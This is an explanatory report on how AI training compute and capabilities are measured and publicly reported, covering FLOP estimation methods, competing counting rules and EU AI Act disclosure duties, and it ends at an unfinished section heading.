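# Public reporting of AI training compute and AI capabilities: definitions, measures and official indicators

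## What AI indicators measure and why governments might publish them

An AI indicator is a figure that tracks the development of artificial intelligence over time, using the same definition in each release. The two kinds that dominate public debate measure training compute and capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capability is what the trained model can do, which testers usually express as a score. Governments have begun to regulate AI based on both, but most of the figures that ministers and journalists quote come from research groups, universities and the companies that build the models.

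### How developers make a large model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. The model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining a leading model uses tens of trillions of tokens and can take more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI.

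The pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a product through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, says that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

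Inference is running a trained model. A single answer uses little energy, but Stanford HAI reports that serving a widely used model can, within months, use more energy in total than training it did. Many current models also reason at length before they reply, so the same model may score higher on a test if the tester lets it compute for longer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, though some laws define the term by training compute instead.

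### FLOP and FLOP/s

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. The two units differ as litres differ from litres per minute. People often confuse them, partly because "FLOPs" can stand for either. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposed dropping that spelling. One reader replied with an example from an online chat, where someone had used "flops" for both the speed of the human brain and the total compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and others had to work out which was which.

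Training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. The fastest supercomputer at the time of that discussion ran at about 10^18 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would need 28 hours for 10^23 operations, 116 days for 10^25, and a little over three years for 10^26. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 means ten times as much computing, though it is easy to misread as a small step.

Real systems span the whole range. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts the Perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine of 1958, at 7 × 10^5 FLOP and estimates GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10^25. Advances do not always come from using more compute, however. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, according to company statements relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*,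 and some of those models advanced the state of the art.

### Inputs, outputs and thresholds

Training compute is an input indicator, like the number of chips in a country or the power supply of its data centres. Output indicators describe what the resulting systems can do. They usually come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, which let testers compare models.

Neither kind of indicator can replace the other. Inputs are useful for early warning because a developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts, when there is no model to test. But they don't directly measure ability, and better methods get more ability out of the same compute, as the Claude example suggests. Test scores are closer to what the public cares about, but they come later and depend on the choice of test.

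An indicator also differs from a threshold. The inflation rate is an indicator, while a rule that raises pensions once inflation passes 3% contains a threshold. In AI law, a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties apply. An indicator can help readers even with a wide margin of error, but applying a threshold requires a yes-or-no decision. Companies also have a reason to keep their training compute just below the threshold.

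### The case for public figures

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published before ChatGPT's release, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do this work themselves. They observed that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, and that calling in experts after each surprise was too slow. Governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing similar for AI. Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question once, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. They predicted that if governments did nothing, industry would fund its own measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

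Whittlestone and Clark assumed that the necessary information was already public. Officials could read research papers and work out the compute behind each result, and the proposal expressly did not ask for privileged access to company information. This assumption was optimistic even then. *Please Report Your Compute* checked the papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 and found none that stated its compute unambiguously, for example as a count of FLOP. The article urged researchers to make such reporting a norm, as they had done with sharing code. Reporting at the frontier has since become less common, so a government that wants these figures today probably has to request or require them.

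A government might want these indicators for forecasting, among other reasons. Scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found between compute and performance, make training compute one of the best predictors of how well a model will perform, and a long public series lets outsiders notice when a trend changes. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on the group's own combined index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. Others can download the scores and test the finding with different curves.

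Published figures can also keep rules proportionate. A model's training compute is known before its risks are, so a regulator can reserve costly safety reviews for the few largest training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, arguing that a company could otherwise train a dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. This argument supports reporting to governments, but it does not by itself establish that the public should see the same data.

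Another reason to publish such information is accountability. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies announce the expected length of a training run, its compute, its dataset and the capability they expect from it. Scaling laws imply that these should be consistent, so outsiders could question a mismatch, and after release anyone could compare the forecast with the outcome. Some developers now accept part of this proposal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Others don't want disclosure to be voluntary. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October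 on a plan from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation to require firms in the United States to disclose AI's role in building new models.

The remaining reason for governments to publish AI indicators is to allow comparisons between countries, but current data are poor for this purpose. Whittlestone and Clark noted that the bodies ranking countries on AI lacked government-level access to data and might not last long. Five years later, Stanford HAI reported that American models used more training compute than Chinese ones, but said this could not be fully substantiated for recent years because the American developers had not reported their compute.

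### The case against

The cost to developers is the weakest objection. Belfield points out that a company planning a frontier training run already has nearly all the information needed, and that writing it down would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. Governments would bear a heavier burden, because testing models continuously takes skilled staff whom companies also want to hire.

The concern about trade secrets is harder to dismiss, because competitors can use training compute figures to estimate a firm's costs and how strong its next model may be. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment discloses that Anthropic, which was calling for more openness, redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators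 had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, granted that publishing his company's pretraining results showed competitors where it stood, but held that the need for shared safety measures mattered more (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Much of the disagreement is about who should see which information. Belfield proposes publishing a limited statement and giving the sensitive detail to the home government alone.

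Another objection is that capability scores can suggest false precision. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like a thermometer's, on which each degree means the same increase in heat. A ten-point gain on one test may reflect a large advance or a trivial one. If Lewis is right, a government that publishes a capability score to one decimal place gives official backing to a distinction that may not exist. The objection applies much more to capability scores than to compute, which at least has a natural unit.

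Some also fear that published figures would encourage a race. Countries and companies want to rise in a league table, and Belfield accepts that firms might change their release plans to beat a rival's announced dates. This worry comes partly from the case for publication itself, since the benefits that Whittlestone and Clark list include finding areas in which a country should maintain its lead and gaining a strategic edge. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a government without data on a rival may assume the worst. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what is published. A monthly table of the best model in each country gives countries a reason to defend their rank, unlike a global total of computing capacity.

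### Stanford's AI Index

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the best-known collection of such figures, the AI Index, every year. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April and covers topics from research and investment to education and public opinion. Its staff collect little of the data themselves. Epoch AI supplies data on models and chips, GitHub on open-source software, and LinkedIn and Lightcast on jobs, while McKinsey supplies survey results. The steering committee includes academics and people from Anthropic and Google. One member, Jack Clark, co-wrote the 2021 proposal. Stanford HAI acknowledges that much of the data in the field comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success, and it releases the raw data behind its charts.

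On compute, the 2026 edition reports that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Analysts infer the totals from company revenue, financial filings and industry reports, and Stanford HAI warns that the figures show broad trends rather than exact counts. The quarterly totals in the accompanying chart give growth of 3.3-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but between four- and fivefold a year when measured from the first quarter of 2022.

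Stanford HAI divides the best score on each benchmark by a human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best model went from about 60% of the baseline to nearly 100% in a year. The most quoted finding is that the gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That figure comes from a single leaderboard, Arena, where people vote between two models' answers and a formula like the one for ranking chess players converts the votes into points. The leaders had 1,503 and 1,464 points. The scale has no true zero, so the percentage means very little. Adding 1,000 points to every score would lower it to 1.6% without changing the gap in points. It is much clearer to describe the lead as a small margin in votes. Under the standard chess formula, 39 points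 means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The comparison also dates quickly. The American leader in March was Claude Opus 4.6, and by December Anthropic had released several newer models.

Disclosure by AI developers is poor. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. Stanford HAI also reproduces results from a separate Stanford project that scores developers out of 100 for openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from changes in the assessment, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores for disclosing compute ranged from full marks for IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, to 11% for Google and zero for OpenAI and Anthropic.

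Several other publishers supply the figures that circulate between editions of the Index:

- Epoch AI maintains the database of models, with estimates of their training compute, on which the Index and many governments' advisers draw.
- METR measures the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a given probability.
- Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the home of the openness scores, and names six companies, OpenAI and Google among them, that score zero on basic information about their models.
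- Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, review the research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, in a document with a British government publication number.
- The developers publish test results with each new model and, since late 2026, some internal measurements that no outsider could have produced.

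## How training compute is defined and counted

Measuring a model's training compute requires deciding which work counts towards the model and then estimating how many operations that work took. The estimate is the easier part, at least for an ordinary pretraining run, where it can be calculated from either the model or the chips and the two results usually agree within a factor of two. Decisions about what to include can change the total by more than that, and companies, regulators and researchers have not agreed on them.

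### Counting from the model

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying parameters by the numbers that represent the text. In the forward pass, the model processes a token to predict the next one. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each layer of the model needs two calculations at this stage, one for its own parameters and another to carry the error back to the layer before it. Each takes about as much work as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, and two plus four gives the standard formula:

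training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Changing the parameters themselves adds very little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of text.

"Training tokens" here means tokens processed, so a text used twice in training counts twice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which include an annex on counting compute under the EU's AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developer had 61 billion tokens of data and went through them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

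Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. According to leo1oel's guide to compute accounting, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, this is the most common source of twofold disagreements between papers. Chip makers count two operations in their advertised speeds, so counting two keeps the model-based method comparable with the hardware-based one.

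The 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training AI models, puts the usual range at 5 to 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. The largest errors come from applying the formula to a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network are made up of many sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Entering 671 billion in the formula instead of the correct 37 billion would overstate the training compute 18-fold. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

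Long texts cause an error in the other direction. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others in the text, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the text even though the number of parameters stays the same. For most training, the extra computation is small. According to leo1oel, the usual condition is that the text should be shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). A footnote in the Commission's annex seems to misstate this condition. It compares the length of the text with the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every language model would meet that condition.

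Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. This can add a full extra forward pass, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token. The repeated calculations add nothing to what the model learns, and the rulebooks below have to specify whether to count them.

### Counting from the hardware

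The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's stated speed for a chip under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Each input can introduce errors. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip can process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format, so using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit training run doubles the estimate. Utilisation is even harder to determine from outside the company. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models, while the Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples,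 which raises the estimate by two-thirds.

Utilisation also has two meanings. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that the model's arithmetic requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated work. If a developer recalculates all its intermediate results, hardware utilisation is about a third higher. The Commission refers to the average utilisation of GPUs, the chips developers use for training, without specifying which kind. Since it excludes recalculated results from the count elsewhere, developers should presumably use model FLOP utilisation.

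*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben, Negele and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, because it works for any training technique and companies regard chip counts as less sensitive than model designs. But this method cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses work on computers that the developer does not control. The model-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, and a company can apply it before the run begins.

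Erben and colleagues propose that companies report both numbers, and would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, though the choice makes little difference for two estimates this close. A large gap between the numbers would give a regulator a reason to ask questions.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Few frontier developers publish enough to test the methods against each other. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model is now old, but it remains a good example because all the inputs are available. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the company chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. All 405 billion parameters therefore count. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

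6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware method, Meta's model card, which appears in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time. Meta put utilisation during the main part of pretraining at about 40%. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The card also lists a total of 39.3 million hours for three models of different sizes. Mistakenly using this total for the largest model alone would give 5.6 × 10^25.

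The hardware estimate is 16% higher. Roughly half of the gap comes from attention, which the simple formula leaves out. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for this model give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 operations per parameter per token. Using 6.5 instead of 6 raises the model-based estimate to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which accounts for the small part of training that used very long texts.

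The rest of the gap probably comes from the hours. Meta's card gives the total GPU time that training required, but the 40% figure measures how fast the chips worked while training was running. Chips also sat idle after hardware failures, and Meta reported only that effective training time exceeded 90% over one 54-day period. Cutting the hours by 7% would lower the hardware estimate to 4.1 × 10^25 as well. If the hours include some post-training, that would also explain part of the gap. Either way, published figures of 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 do not contradict each other.

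### Counting post-training

Post-training compute is calculated the same way, but this phase involves more than processing text and updating weights. For fine-tuning on example answers, the factor of 6 still applies, and the totals are usually small. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, around 1% of pretraining compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model first writes the answers it learns from. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model processes while writing an answer, and six for each token it then trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two more for a reference model, a second model that also processes every answer. Developers typically use the reference model's probabilities to keep the trained model from changing too much. The total is about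 ten operations per parameter for each token, if the developer trains on every answer.

Developers often discard many of the answers a model generates for training. Suppose a model generates ten answers of equal length and trains on only one, with no reference model. For each token kept, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes 6, so applying the pretraining formula to the kept tokens would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. The gap between generation and training can be far larger in game-playing systems. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues.

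Whether a count includes post-training mattered less when post-training used a negligible amount of compute. By 2025, reinforcement learning used enough to change the total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training accounted for about 20% of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1 model.

### Three sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives the position of an association of large AI developers. The Commission's guidelines, from July 2025, do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, take a much broader view than either. They start from the whole development process, which they define as curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing them. The last column of the table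 applies that definition and adds their objections to the Forum's brief.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | No separate rule | Count | Count, as model training |
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count the work of generating it, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Count, as data curation |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No rule | Leave out | Count, as model training |
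| Abandoned branches | Leave out | Leave out if they helped only through lessons that people learned | Count |
| Experiments | Leave out discarded versions | Leave out on the same condition | Count, as model training |
| Recalculated intermediate results | Leave out | Leave out | Object to leaving them out |
| Numerical precision | Count all operations equally | Count all operations equally | Definition does not settle this |
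| Merged models | Add the parts together if the developer trains the combination further | Add the parts together, including existing parameters used as a starting point | Object to counting only models trained end to end |
| Modified models | Report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period | Add the original developer's later training; for another company, compare the added compute with the original | Definition does not settle this |
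| Permitted error | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate | Definition does not settle this |

The Commission defines training compute in two ways, so the same model can have two correct totals under one document. Developers count only the compute that directly changes the parameters when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, for which the Commission's guide figure is 10^23 FLOP. They apply the broader rules in the table to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for models with "systemic risk".

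#### Experiments and abandoned branches

The Forum argues that a discarded branch's operations should not count because the branch contributes no information explicitly to the final model. The Commission similarly excludes work that improves a model only through what people learn from that work. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to published research, which also helps later models, though no one adds its compute to theirs.

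Casper and colleagues object that the Forum's exclusions let developers leave out large parts of the development process. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. But counting all of this compute is difficult, because one experiment may inform several later models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Leaving experiments out seems reasonable for a figure about a single model, but readers need to know that the figure is far smaller than the compute used to develop the model.

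#### Synthetic data and teachers

Synthetic data are training examples generated by an AI model. The Commission includes the compute used to generate them because the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. Public datasets are exempt, since developers may be unable to tell which text in them is synthetic.

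Erben and colleagues had recommended not counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argued that synthetic data can be reused for other models, as human-written text can, and that the rules should not treat a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. Under the Commission's exemption, a developer could also lower its count by publishing a dataset, even though the model would not change.

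Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but if the developer runs the teacher to produce private training data, that compute falls under the rule on synthetic data. In support of the exclusion, Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably measure how much of a helper model's training carries over into the model it helps to train. One teacher may also have many students, and adding its full training compute to each would count the same operations several times.

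The argument for including a teacher model's compute in the student's total is that excluding it makes a threshold easy to avoid. A company could use most of its compute to train a teacher, keep it in-house, and release a student that appears to have needed very little. This is a serious problem if the purpose is to find capable models, but it matters less if the purpose is to add up compute across an industry, where counting the teacher once is enough.

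#### Recalculation and precision

The Forum excludes recalculated results because they only replace numbers that the chips could have kept in memory. This is sensible if compute is meant to indicate capability, but it makes the reported figures harder to check. An inspector working from chip records would count up to eight operations per parameter and token where the company reports six. The inspector's figure could then be a third higher than the company's, exceeding the Commission's 30% margin even though the company had followed the rules.

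The Forum and the Commission agree that a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues support this rule because, for the same number of operations, training at higher precision produces an only marginally better model. The rule fits less well for experimental designs that replace most multiplications with additions. For one such design, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, but they derive this figure from energy use rather than a count of operations.

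#### Merged and modified models

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models or use existing models as parts of a new one. If a developer built a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest one, 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that the parts already had. They concede that a company could hide compute this way. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26 FLOP. The total is the same under the Forum's rule if the developer then trains the combined model.

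Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model may take on legal duties of its own if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Later training by the original developer counts towards the model's total.

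Under the Forum's approach, if several versions of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in each period, such as six months. The Forum says that assessing every version would be very expensive and add little information.

#### How exact the number has to be

The Forum's 5% and the Commission's 30% measure different things. The Forum's figure limits how much a company may leave out to simplify its calculation, while the Commission's margin covers the whole estimate, including the uncertainty of a forecast made before training begins. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives a result about 6% below the detailed calculation, which is slightly over the Forum's limit and well within the Commission's margin.

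A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the Commission could, within the permitted error, have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold. The Commission still wants developers to give two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, when they notify it of a model. Anyone who republishes these numbers should include the margin of error, because the second digit looks more certain than it is.

### One programme, several totals

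Counting rules can greatly change the training compute reported for a model. In a hypothetical case, a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. It had earlier used 8 × 10^25 to train a teacher model, and it used 1.5 × 10^25 on branches that it abandoned during development.

| What the company counts | Total FLOP |
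|---|---|
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 7 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 8 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus abandoned branches | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teacher | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Everything | 1.75 × 10^26 |

The Forum's brief excludes the branches and has no rule for synthetic data or teacher models, so the company could report 7 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines it would report 8 × 10^25, or 7 × 10^25 if it made the synthetic data public. Under the definition that Casper and colleagues use, the total would be 1.75 × 10^26.

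All of these totals exceed the EU's current threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, and at that level whether the model was covered would depend only on the counting rule. Every combination that includes both the teacher and the model's own training reaches 10^26, but none without the teacher does. The Commission's 30% margin makes the result less certain, since 8 × 10^25 plus 30% is 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the proposed threshold.

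Voluntary statements have the same problem. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 Claude models, for instance, covered post-training, but to compare it with another company's figure, a reader would also need to know how each company had treated synthetic data and teacher models. If a company published the five components separately, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred, but the company would also reveal more about its methods.

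### Is there a formal standard?

There appears to be no ISO, IEEE or European technical standard for counting training compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted the gap some years ago and urged ISO, IEEE and the American standards agency NIST to begin work with companies that already tracked their own compute use. It pointed to financial accounts, which investors can compare because companies follow the same principles. In 2025 Erben and colleagues still found no standardised method that worked across model designs and training methods. The Commission's annex lets developers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so it does not fill the gap. It is unclear whether any of the standards bodies has since started a draft.

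Training compute is hard to define partly because training methods change faster than standards bodies usually work. Erben and colleagues remarked that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning so much more important. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as the technology does, and Casper and colleagues include regular updates to thresholds and standards among their seven principles. But updating the rule makes figures from different years harder to compare. If teacher models' compute began to count in 2027, reported compute would jump that year even if no company had trained anything larger. Statisticians could correct for this only if developers had kept separate figures for each component of their older models' compute.

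## What developers must report and what the public sees

Developers may have to report a model's training compute to a government, but they rarely have to publish it. The European Union collects the figure for the largest models and keeps it confidential. California uses training compute to decide which models its law covers but does not ask developers to report it. The White House has a framework for reviewing frontier models, but by September 2026 it had not revealed what brings a model under review, so outsiders could not tell whether compute mattered.

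### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on the "provider". This is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. The provider calculates the training compute itself, and the European Commission expects an estimate before a large pretraining run starts.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". The Commission considers this amount typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the standard formula, such a model would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rules may not cover a model above the threshold if it can do only narrow tasks, and they may cover one below it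 if it has wide abilities.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training and the training time, according to the relevant annex, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The annex lists the number of floating-point operations only as an example, so a provider could arguably state the resources in another form, such as chip-hours.

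The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if the office requests it. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. Until the office requests it, the compute figure stays in the company's files. Businesses that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* does not list compute among the contents. Providers of open-source models may not have to keep the official documentation unless the model presents "systemic risk". The Act may therefore not require anyone to record the training compute of an open-source model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

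### Notification above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The article also lets the Commission change this threshold. A model with such capabilities counts as presenting systemic risk, so its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

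Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it becomes known that the model will pass it. A company that commits to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that its model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks can start before training begins. The Commission could then learn of the model months before anyone can test it.

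The notification must give the estimated compute and explain how the provider calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider can also argue that the model presents no systemic risk despite its size, for instance because its capabilities fall well short of those of the leading models. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as presenting systemic risk.

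All of this relies on the provider's own figure. If the AI Office doubts it, it can demand documents and further information, and the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers. Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes verifying both declared and undeclared runs as an unsolved problem. The lack of a standard for counting compute also makes checking harder. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any technical standards for general-purpose models.

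### What the EU publishes

Providers send their notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform that protects the confidentiality of the documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 78 of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article doesn't name training compute as a secret, but companies can argue that it is one, and nothing in the Act requires the Commission to publish the figure.

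The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one yet, and Article 52 sets no deadline. Even a complete list would give the public little information about training compute, because the Act does not require it to include the figures. Readers could assume that most listed models used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission might have designated some that used less and removed some that used more after hearing from their providers.

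The list would also be hard to match to products. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, even if the provider sells the versions under different names. This is convenient for companies, which often release small updates, and it avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model. But the Commission concedes that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public, so an outsider who found a model on the list might not know which of the company's products it covered.

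The definition also affects deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because later versions belong to the same model, a product released in 2026 may also have until then if it comes from an older pretraining run.

Providers must publish one document about training, a summary of the content they used, which does not cover the amount of compute. On 29 August 2026, a year after this duty took effect, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received a separate set of requests about safety and security. Enforcement of a legal duty to publish compute might be similarly slow, though a single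 number is easier to supply than a description of trillions of tokens.

### The 2026 amendments and the age of the threshold

The AI Omnibus, the first regulation to amend the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 or later. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) pointed out. The two-week deadline and the duty to publish a list remain in Article 52. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still gives August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

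The amendments also left open whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold. Lawmakers chose it with 2023 technology in mind. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged a change but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

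Raising the compute threshold would spare some companies from safety duties that may no longer suit their models. It would also mean fewer notifications, so the Commission would have to request compute figures that it now receives automatically. Lawmakers could keep those automatic reports by raising the threshold only for the safety duties, but the Act currently uses the same number for both.

### The revoked federal reporting rule

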